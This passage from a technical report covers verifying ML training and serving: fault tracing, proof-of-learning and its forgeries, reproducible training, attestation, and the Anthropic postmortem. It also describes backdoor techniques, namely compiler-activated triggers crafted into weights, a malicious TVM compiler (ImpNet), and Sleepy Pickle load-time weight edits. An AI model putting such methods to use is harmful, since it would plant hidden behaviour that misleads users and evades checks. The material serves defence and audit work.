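3. If the hashes differ and there is no majority, it runs a third copy on spare machines to show which half is wrong.
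4. The team removes the faulty group and resumes training from the latest verified checkpoint.
5. Away from the main run, SDCHunter repeats the step on the faulty group and on a healthy one. It compares the tensors layer by layer, and the first difference leads to the defective GPU.

The main run can resume within an hour, whereas diagnosis used to take days. Zheng and colleagues report 40 successes, which they describe in some places as incidents and in others as GPUs. SDCHunter detected all the confirmed defects in their production data, but that data would not include defects that no method found. It detected 91% of the errors they inserted deliberately.

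Deterministic training changed ByteDance's step time by less than 0.01%. Other teams may pay more, because ByteDance wrote some of the deterministic kernels itself.

Adding more checks to a suspicious training run can slow it down and hide a fault without fixing it. Checking the output of every kernel added 684% to the running time. On two defective GPUs, heavy monitoring made errors less frequent, probably because it changed the timing of the operations.

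SDCHunter can't detect tampered libraries, because the two sets of machines it compares run the same software and would produce the same wrong bits. The comparison still helps with diagnosis, because if two healthy sets of machines produce identical but wrong results, the cause is almost certainly in the software, the data or the model's design.

### Tracing a deviation to its cause

When a check fails, the team should first save the last checkpoint before the deviation, the data for the following steps, the random seeds and the exact list of installed packages. It can then repeat those steps while changing one thing at a time.

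| Replay | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same machines, same software | The deviation moves or disappears | A faulty GPU or nondeterministic code |
| Other machines, same software | The deviation is identical | Software, data or settings |
| Other machines, fresh copies of the same package versions | The deviation disappears | Altered files in the old installation |
| Other machines, an older version of one package | The deviation disappears | A change in that package |

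Tampering can look like a hardware defect. Altered code might act at random steps or only on GPU number 17. To tell them apart, the team can assign number 17 to a different physical GPU. Software is the more likely cause if the error moves to the new GPU, and hardware is more likely if it stays with the original one.

Swapping packages one at a time is the clearest method for a few suspect packages, but it is slow for a library such as Transformers, which has 305 dependencies. The team can't limit the search to the package where the wrong result appears, because any other package may have overwritten the function. Bisection is faster. The team replaces half of the packages with known good versions and repeats the step. If the deviation disappears, the cause is in the replaced half; otherwise it is in the other half. Each test halves the number of suspect packages, so nine tests are enough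 for 305. Some versions don't work together, so the team has to swap them as a group. Bisection can also give misleading results if two packages cause the fault only in combination.

The same method finds the responsible change within a package. If 1,000 code changes separate a good version from a bad one, ten tests will identify the first bad change.

Teams can make this easier by testing every update separately. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) describes this routine for its modified version of torchtitan, a PyTorch training library. The laboratory merged changes from the original project 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, it runs 50 deterministic steps and compares the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use with stored values. If there is any difference at all, the team bisects to find the change that caused it. Some differences will be harmless, such as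 when a new kernel adds numbers in a different order, but the team learns about them one update at a time. The test would miss code that stays inactive for the first 50 steps.

Intermittent faults need repeated tests. If a fault appears in one replay out of five, a single clean replay is weak evidence that it is gone, and the team needs 14 in a row to be 95% sure. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs gave a wrong result in only one replay out of 100 million, so repetition alone can't always rule out a fault.

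### Deciding which checkpoints to discard

If a team fixes the software but continues from a checkpoint saved after the fault began, the model keeps whatever it learned from the faulty steps. The team therefore has to find the first affected step, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem.

If the fault breaks an invariant, the team can check the saved checkpoints in order, or by bisection if the violation persists once it has begun. For the BLOOM fault, the team would find the first checkpoint with mismatched LayerNorm copies and return to the one before it. For other faults, the team can replay the steps after a checkpoint with repaired software on healthy machines and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. The team can safely restart from the last checkpoint before the first mismatch, provided that all earlier intervals match.

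Infrequent faults corrupt more checkpoints because they take longer to notice. If a GPU's errors show up in the loss only about once in 10,000 steps, Zheng and colleagues estimate that ten or more checkpoints are corrupted by the time engineers react. They estimate that retraining would amount to about 1.5% of the full run, and call this figure optimistic.

Waiting ten days, as in the BLOOM case, can waste much more computing time. Ten days on 384 GPUs is about 92,000 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives roughly one million GPU-hours for the whole run, so this is 9% of the total. The BLOOM developers merged the mismatched weights instead of discarding the work. That is reasonable after an accidental fault if the merged model performs well in tests, but it is much riskier after tampering, because a backdoored model can also perform well.

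If the team finds tampered code but can't tell when it first took effect, the installation records show the earliest time it could have. The team should discard every checkpoint saved after the compromised package reached the training machines, even if the loss looked normal at the time.

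## Repeating or proving the training computation

Monitoring a training run helps the people who control the machines, but a customer, a regulator or a separate audit team usually has only the developer's word for how a model was trained. To check that account, they can recompute parts of the training, have two parties train the same model and compare the results, check a mathematical proof of the computation, or rely on a signed report from the hardware.

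All four methods mainly show whether the stated program ran on the stated data. If a tampered library is part of that program, a faithful rerun produces the same backdoor, so whether the check exposes the tampering depends on whose software the outsider uses to run it.

### Recomputing sampled segments

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to settle who had trained a stolen model and to check work done on other people's machines. In their method, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, the order of the training examples and hashes of those examples. A verifier then takes these steps:

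1. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the stated distribution.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and select the largest moves in each epoch.
3. Load the checkpoint before each selected move and repeat the training steps up to the next one.
4. Accept the segment if the result is within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint.

The verifier needs this tolerance because training is nondeterministic. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. For a small image model, repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001, but repeating the whole training gave 0.955. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced that error only to 0.569. A verifier therefore has to check short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint.

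Rerunning the segments where the weights changed most helps catch a trainer who faked the training history with little computation, because faked histories tend to contain large jumps. It is a poor way to look for tampering, since a model can learn a backdoor through many small updates. Choosing segments at random is better for that, provided the trainer has handed over hashes of all the checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will pick. If 1% of the segments were altered, 100 random reruns have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and 300 reruns have a 95% chance.

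If a run is divided into 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them repeats 3% of the training. But this requires saving 10,000 full checkpoints, which would take 23,000 TB for a model the size of BLOOM. With 1,000 checkpoints, rerunning 300 segments would repeat 30% of the training. Sampling is also poor at catching rare changes. If only one segment was altered, the verifier has to rerun 95% of the segments to have a 95% chance of including it.

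### Forged histories and proof of training data

Researchers soon found ways to forge these records, including those in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe four kinds of forgery:

- **Chosen starting weights.** The forger starts close to the finished model, with weights that still pass the randomness test.
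- **Chosen data.** The forger invents or reorders examples so that each gradient points towards the finished model.
- **Gluing.** The forger joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides the data used earlier in the second run.
- **Interpolation.** The forger fills the gap between two glued runs with weighted averages, so that no single jump stands out.

Choi and colleagues counter the first two by deriving the random seed from the data. The trainer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a short random number and hashes the result to get the seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed and therefore different starting weights, so a forger can't tailor the data to the weights.

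Against gluing and interpolation, they use the tendency of models to memorise recent examples for a while:

memorisation of a text = average loss on unseen texts − loss on that text

If the average loss on unseen texts is 3.20 and the loss on a training text is 3.05, the memorisation is 0.15. Memorisation normally jumps just after the model trains on the text and then fades. Texts that the trainer claims to have used between the ninth and tenth checkpoints should therefore show their largest jump at the tenth. Interpolated checkpoints lack this pattern. Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Checking 1% of the texts in each segment takes about 1.3% of the original training computation.

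The memorisation test can't reveal secret extra data because the verifier doesn't have it. Rerunning the affected segment did reveal the extra data, even when it amounted to only 5%. But Choi and colleagues warn that their method misses small additions and can't yet find backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the training data doesn't exist beforehand.

The seed is the most useful part for detecting a compromised library, because an outsider can use it to check the starting weights and the data order on a clean machine. A hidden task in the loss function is harder to detect. The model would probably pass the memorisation test, because it still memorises its ordinary texts. Rerunning a segment with a clean library would reveal the hidden task if the task moved the weights by more than the tolerance.

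### Making two runs agree exactly

A verifier who can reproduce a run bit for bit doesn't need a tolerance for numerical differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by having the trainer compute each operation at higher precision than the model needs and then round the result. Results from different GPUs usually differ only in the extra digits, which rounding removes.

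The exceptions are results close to a rounding boundary. Suppose the program rounds to two decimals. If one GPU gets 1.2449999 and another gets 1.2450001, the first result becomes 1.24 and the second 1.25. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such results, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of a 23-million-parameter image model and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

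Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that this method relies on all disagreements staying within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. The rounding records also take up 18 MB per GPT-2 training step. Arun and colleagues, who work at Gensyn, a company that develops software for distributed AI training, instead fix the order of operations in their library, RepOps. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, such as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃. RepOps computes many entries in parallel but always adds the terms of each one in the same order, so every GPU rounds at the same points.

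Gensyn has since trained a complete language model this way. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 48 H100 GPUs over 29.5 days. Anyone can replay a training step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get identical bits. Fixing the order of additions wasn't enough for this:

- Some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two.
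- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, not on how a GPU divides up the work.
- The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.
- The GPUs combine their gradients in a fixed pattern that one device can repeat.

The table compares training times with those of ordinary training. The GPT-2 figure comes from Arun and colleagues' comparison of the two methods.

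| Method and model | Hardware | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding, GPT-2 | NVIDIA GPUs | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| RepOps, Llama with 1 billion parameters | A100 GPU | 1.7 times |
| The same | T4, a smaller GPU | 4.7 times |
| RepOps, fine-tuning Llama with 8 billion parameters | A100 GPU | 2.3 times |
| RepOps, Open-1B with 8-bit numbers | 48 H100 GPUs | 5.2 times |
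| The same, with 16-bit numbers | 48 H100 GPUs | 8.8 times |

The Open-1B figures are higher partly because Donaghy and colleagues compared their model with PyTorch's much faster compiled 16-bit training, while Arun and colleagues used 32-bit numbers on both sides of their comparison. The 5.2-times slowdown excludes the hashing of the training state, which the released run did at every step. With hashing, the slowdown works out to 6.7 times.

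Training is much easier to repeat exactly on one type of machine, as ByteDance's deterministic training showed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for the large language model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic end to end. An auditor with the same hardware and software could in principle repeat steps of such a run exactly.

Donaghy and colleagues publish the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, and want volunteers to together replay all 80,957 steps. Replaying every step would expose even a single altered one, which sampling usually misses. They write that their audit guarantees the model was trained exactly as declared. However, the audit would not detect a fault in RepOps itself, because the volunteers also use RepOps and would reproduce the fault.

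Such a fault occurred during development. A kernel that computes gradients for the attention layers returned only zeros for the part of each layer that forms queries. The developers found the fault because the gradient norm had been rising slowly since about 116 billion tokens. A replay with the same kernel would have produced the same zeros and matching hashes.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

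Verde, which Arun and colleagues built around RepOps, lets a client with little computing power find out which of two trainers is wrong. Both trainers receive the same model, data and settings, and each returns a hash of the result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee, who may be the client, searches for the first point where the trainers disagree.

Suppose the run has 1,000,000 steps and both trainers saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints.

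1. The trainers send the hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the last one on which they agree, which leaves a stretch of 10,000 steps.
2. The trainers repeat those 10,000 steps and save 100 new checkpoints. The next comparison leaves 100 steps.
3. They repeat these 100 steps and hash every one, which identifies the first step with different results.
4. For that step, each trainer lists every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.

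Each trainer repeats 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes.

How the referee decides depends on what the trainers disagree about. If they list different operations, the referee compares both lists with the model the client specified. If they list different inputs, each trainer has to show that its input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation they agreed on. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

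If only one trainer has a compromised library, this procedure detects and locates the tampering. A hidden loss term adds operations that the client's model doesn't contain, and an altered kernel gives a different output for the same input. The client pays for at least two complete training runs, and RepOps makes them slower.

Verde guarantees the right result only if at least one trainer is honest. Arun and colleagues add that the trainers should be unlikely to collude or suffer "related faults", and give a shared data centre as an example of the risk. A shared package is just as risky, because if both trainers installed the same tampered release, their hashes would match and the referee would never examine anything. A referee running the same altered kernel as the dishonest trainer would also reject the honest one.

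### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a trainer show others that a computation was correct without making them repeat it. Many such proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing else about the weights or the data. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights, which work like hashes, so that neither can be swapped later. The trainer then expresses the training step as a large set of equations and proves that the committed numbers and the new weights satisfy them.

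Checking an answer can be far cheaper than computing it. Take the claim that two matrices A and B have the product C:

- A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), C = (19, 22; 43, 50)

To check that C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector, for example r = (3, 1), and multiplies it by B, which gives (21, 29), and then multiplies the result by A, which gives (79, 179). Multiplying r by C also gives (79, 179), so C passes. If the trainer had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last number would have been 180 and C would have failed. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Proof systems use more elaborate checks that also hide the numbers.

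Most of the work lies in producing the proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, still consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model. Their example of a proof of full training is Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image model with roughly 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would take 2.3 years, even though VGG-11 is 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

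*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains how Kaizen keeps its proofs small. Each new proof covers the current training step and confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the size of the final proof doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Fine-tuning is more practical to prove if it changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates of this method. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving time per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one with twice the rank, and so roughly twice as many weights. The final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds. Proving 10,000 steps with the smaller adapter would take about 47 hours.

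Liang and colleagues handle larger models by proving a finished model's loss instead of its training computation. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the checkpoint's loss on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer can't adjust the model to them. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, but these times cover the main operations measured separately, not a complete proof. The method guarantees only that a benchmark score wasn't falsified, so it misses backdoors as other benchmarks do.

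Proofs of the training steps are a stronger defence against a compromised library, because they test whether the results satisfy the training equations, not whether a particular program ran. If an altered kernel returns a wrong matrix product, the result doesn't satisfy the equations and the trainer can't produce a valid proof. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the public must also know the training algorithm to check the proof. A reader could therefore find a hidden loss term in the equations.

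A proof of training doesn't protect against tampered code if a tool derives the proof's equations from that code, since the proof would then confirm the tampered computation. Proofs also usually replace floating-point numbers with integers or fixed-point numbers, which, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, changes the numerical model. Such a proof doesn't certify the exact arithmetic of an ordinary PyTorch run, so the trainer must also train with the proof system's arithmetic.

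### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what the machine is running at a particular time. Package attestations instead describe how a file was made.

On current systems, an outsider receives two statements, one from the main processor and one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the main processor signs a hash of the virtual machine as it was at launch. The virtual machine is the isolated software environment that contains the training program. The GPU signs its own report with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), this report contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware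 and configuration, and identifies the driver. The GPU accepts work only after both statements have passed verification.

Kernels reach the GPU after it has issued its report, so the report can't include them, and it doesn't identify PyTorch or the weights either. The processor's statement covers the training library only if the library was in the virtual machine's image at launch. If a script installs packages with pip after launch, the hash stays the same whatever those packages contain.

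Attesting the application separately can fill this gap. *EnclaveX* (2026) does this in addition to attesting the processor and the GPU. The whole procedure takes about 1.2 seconds, roughly 1% longer than without the application attestation.

Physical protection varies between GPU generations. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted. The newer B100 encrypts both. Link encryption matters for training large models because the GPUs constantly exchange data.

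An attestation is most useful against tampering by the company that operates the machines. If a cloud provider replaced a file in the image before launch, the hash would change. An attestation doesn't help against a malicious package that the developers put in the image, because the hash then matches the tampered software. Overwriting a function in memory during training doesn't change the launch hash either. To know what software the hash represents, an outsider needs to rebuild the image from reviewed source and compare the hashes. The attested program should also sign a hash of the final weights, or the trainer could present a valid attestation with a different model.

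### Independently written operators

A verifier can replace the trainer's kernels with operators that someone else wrote from their mathematical definitions. Fixing the order of operations makes this practical. Arun and colleagues' rule for matrix products takes nine lines of pseudocode, so another programmer could write a slow version and require its output to match the trainer's bit for bit. An independently written gradient operator for the attention layers would have exposed the zeros at Open-1B's first affected step.

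For an exact match, however, the programmer has to know the order and rounding of every operation. Gensyn describes the main rules, but its RepOps library is proprietary. *TAO* (2025) avoids the need for an exact match by giving each operation its own tolerance, based on theoretical rounding limits and measured errors. This lets verifiers use ordinary, fast kernels, but they lose the certainty of an exact match. *TAO* also narrows a dispute to one operation.

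Independent operators can check a run by recomputing a random sample of its steps or, in a system like Verde, only the disputed operation. But a dispute requires at least one trainer with an untampered library. If every trainer installed the same tampered release, a random sample can still expose the tampering.

Checking that each operator computes correctly will not reveal a hidden loss term, because the term consists of ordinary multiplications and additions. If a verifier takes the list of operations from the trainer's program and recomputes each one independently, every result will match. The same is true of the gradient-accumulation fault, where the library divided correctly by the wrong number. To find either, the verifier has to derive the list of operations from the published description of the model and its loss, and compare it with the list the program carried out.

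## Checking compilers and serving software

A correctly trained model can still give users wrong answers. After training, engineers usually compile the model to make it faster, copy its file to other machines and load it into separate serving software. Each step can change the model's behaviour after the team has tested it.

### How compilation changes a prediction

A compiler speeds up a model by merging and rearranging its operations. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiny model that computes (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0. The compiler simplifies this to 0.1x + 0.2 by working out the constants in advance. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but the computer rounds at different points, so the results can differ in the last digits.

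They measured such differences in three image models with the compilers torch.compile, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime. On 100 random test images, compilation changed the outputs in every set-up, but always by less than a millionth, and the predicted labels stayed the same.

An image model gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest, so a tiny change in the scores can alter the answer only when the top two are almost equal. Suppose "cat" scores 4.2000000 and "dog" 4.1999995. If compilation lowers the first score by 0.0000005 and raises the second by the same amount, the answer changes from cat to dog. Ordinary images rarely produce such close scores, but an attacker can design a model in which a tiny difference decides the answer.

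### A crafted model and an honest compiler

Chen, Peng and colleagues built models that have no working backdoor until an unmodified compiler processes them. The attacker publishes the model and needs no access to the victim's computer. The method has four steps:

1. Split the model at its first activation layer, which typically passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.
2. Design a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the picture, that makes the first part of the model produce unusually large values.
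3. Run the first part with and without compilation, and look for a threshold that triggered images exceed only in the compiled version.
4. Subtract this threshold just before the activation layer. Then fine-tune the rest of the model to give the attacker's answer when a value gets through, and the correct answer otherwise.

For example, a triggered image might produce 5.000000 in the original model and 5.000001 in the compiled one. Subtracting 5.000000 leaves zero in the original and 0.000001 in the compiled model. The later layers have been trained to react to that small signal.

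The researchers tested six image models with the three compilers, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as guessing would, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of images. (The paper's abstract rounds this to 100%.) On images without the trigger, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary comparison of the two would have raised little suspicion. The attack also succeeded 99% of the time on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

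The crafted models were up to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than clean ones. Somebody who downloads such a model is unlikely to notice the difference, because they have no clean version to compare it with.

Trying a second compiler does not reliably reveal a backdoor. Some backdoors made for one compiler also worked with all the others. The researchers also made one that worked 99.8% of the time with torch.compile on a GPU but no better than chance in the other five set-ups, so a test on a CPU would have missed it.

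They then looked for accidental triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Starting from ordinary photographs, they adjusted the pixels until the model's top two scores were nearly equal and checked whether compilation changed the answer. If it did, they kept replacing the less important pixel values with random ones as long as compilation still changed the answer at least 80% of the time. They found triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

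These accidental triggers are much less alarming than planted ones. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels. If the picture had the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, the trigger still fixed about half of it. The trigger also only switches the model between two answers that were already almost equally likely. The result shows that popular models lack a guarantee against such changes, but it doesn't show that anyone could easily exploit them.

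Neither of the two defences that Chen, Peng and colleagues consider solves the problem. In the three models they tried, fine-tuning reduced the trigger's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% in clean models. It also left many accidental triggers in place. Formal verification, which tries to prove that each compiler transformation is correct, currently covers only some transformations. It also looks for logical errors, and the rounding differences here are a normal result of compilation rather than a logical error.

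The simplest protection is to run the model without compiling it, but this is slower. A team can also run a sample of real requests through the uncompiled model and compare its answers with the compiled model's.

### A compromised compiler

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite case, in which the model is clean and the compiler is malicious. They altered the TVM compiler so that it left every model's weights unchanged but added a detector for a trigger and a switch that replaced the model's answer when the detector found one.

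For text, the trigger was a pattern of distances between repeated words. In one example, the word "and" appeared at seven chosen spacings of up to nine tokens each. This allows 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) patterns, and the chosen one did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The same detector responded to blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many fonts. For pictures, the trigger was a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on inputs without the trigger.

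A tester who knew the style of the text trigger could in principle try all 4.8 million patterns. Trying every picture pattern is impossible.

Many of the usual checks miss the backdoor. Scans of the weights and the training data find nothing because the backdoor isn't in either. Metamorphic testing, which rewrites a model in ways that shouldn't affect its results and checks that they stay the same, fails because the backdoor stays inactive during the tests. A signature on the compiled file identifies who signed it but doesn't show whether the file is free of backdoors.

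Clifford and colleagues also examined the machine code of an infected language model. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. The names of the added functions hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who distributes compiled models can remove those names. The researchers consider detection possible for someone who knows exactly what to look for, but not in general.

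One defense is to run each input twice, once with a little random noise added, because the noise could destroy the trigger and make the two answers differ. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue for provenance at every stage, and urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

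The remedies for the two attacks are different:

| | Crafted model, honest compiler | Clean model, compromised compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the backdoor | The weights, in a form that only compilation activates | The compiled program |
| Compiling again with a clean copy of the same compiler | The backdoor returns | The backdoor disappears |
| Running the model uncompiled | The trigger has no effect | The trigger has no effect |
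| Most useful safeguard | A trusted source for the model | A compiler built from reviewed source |

If compilation is reproducible, a team can detect a compromised compiler by compiling the model on two independent installations and comparing the hashes of the outputs. The installations must not share the compromised compiler. Rebuilding the compiler from source does not guarantee this, because a compromised compiler used for the rebuild can insert the same tampering into the new copy.

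### Accidental bugs in PyTorch's compiler

Compilers also contain ordinary mistakes. Li and colleagues searched reports about torch.compile from the two years up to April 2025 and found 116 confirmed bugs that silently produced wrong results. One prevented OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

| Stage of compilation | Bugs | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the program as a graph | 18 | The compiler misses or removes an instruction that affects the result |
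| Reusing a stored graph | 5 | The compiler doesn't notice that the inputs or the model's internal state have changed |
| Breaking operations into simpler ones | 21 | The simpler operations don't match the original in unusual cases |
| Writing low-level code | 23 | The new code uses a less stable formula or the wrong number format |
| Changing data in place | 25 | The compiler loses track of two names that refer to the same memory |
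| Arranging data in memory | 14 | The next operation expects a different arrangement |
| Other | 10 | Wrong precision, unsuitable settings or faults in other software |

The standard test runs a model with and without compilation and compares the outputs. Li and colleagues evaluated five tools that generate such tests automatically. Together, the tools found only 26 of 77 known bugs, and none of the 15 in the first two rows of the table.

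Most tools can miss compiler bugs because they run each compiled model only once. In one reported bug, a model was supposed to return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 over six runs, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated graph. The first four outputs were correct, so a single run would not have revealed the bug. A compiler test therefore has to run the same model repeatedly while changing the size of its inputs and its internal state.

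Li and colleagues also built a tool, AlignGuard, which uses language models to extract patterns from old bugs and insert them into PyTorch's existing tests. It found 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and gave 14 high priority. In one case, adding 1 and 1 as complex numbers gave 2 + i instead of 2. The original tests had passed, so they were not enough to rule out such errors.

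### Changes while a model is loading

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can run any Python code when the file is opened.

In *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits describes Sleepy Pickle, a technique that attacks the model instead of the computer. The attacker adds code to a pickle file. When somebody loads the file, the code changes some of the model's weights in memory or replaces the functions that process its inputs and outputs. In a demonstration, Trail of Bits made the language model GPT-2-XL give dangerous medical advice by changing a small part of its weights. The added code made the file less than 0.1% larger and checked the computer's time zone to determine whether to run the attack.

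Comparing the weights on disk with the originals does not reveal the change, because it happens only in memory. A hash of the whole file would reveal code added after publication, but not code that was there from the start. The malicious code can also be in a different pickle file that the same program loads, leaving the model's own file clean.

A team can detect altered weights by hashing them after loading and comparing the hashes with those a separate, clean program computed from the stored weights. Hashing the weights doesn't reveal replaced functions, so the team also needs to compare the loaded model's outputs with those of a clean installation.

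Safer formats such as SafeTensors avoid the problem by storing the weights as data without instructions, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Some of these repositories also offer a safe format. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that developers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model to SafeTensors.

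People who have to use pickle can choose a restricted loader, which allows only approved operations, or scan the file first. According to Qin and colleagues, one restricted loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, and PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and judges their purpose. It detected all 92 malicious files in a test set they built, with false alarms on 0.7% of harmless files. Attackers who know how DITTO works may evade it more often than that test suggests, and Trail of Bits considers scanners and restricted loaders ineffective against determined attackers.

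### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three accidental faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Start | What users received |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
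| New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates) | Answers in which the most probable token was sometimes unavailable |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests between servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small error rate can reach many users because each sends many messages. At a constant 0.8%, somebody who sends 45 independent messages has a 30% chance of being affected. In reality, the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so the messages were not independent and some people were affected much more than others.

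The third fault had a longer history. Claude's software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but Google's XLA compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a fast but approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

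Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had tried changes on small groups of users first. Its evaluations didn't show the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Averaging over all requests also makes such a fault harder to detect. If a misdirected request lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 70%, and 0.8% of requests are affected, the average score falls by 0.08 percentage points, far less than the normal error of a benchmark. Even if 16% are affected, it falls by only 1.6 points.

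User complaints led Anthropic to discover the faults. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback, but by the end of the month they were frequent enough for the company to investigate. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the team did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day.

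Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly slower. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. An evaluation on a separate test server would not have revealed the first fault, because its requests would not have passed through the faulty routing.

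### When training and serving software disagree

In reinforcement learning, a serving fault can damage the model's weights. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training library adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with serving software such as vLLM because it is much faster, then calculate the gradients with the training library. Both use the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

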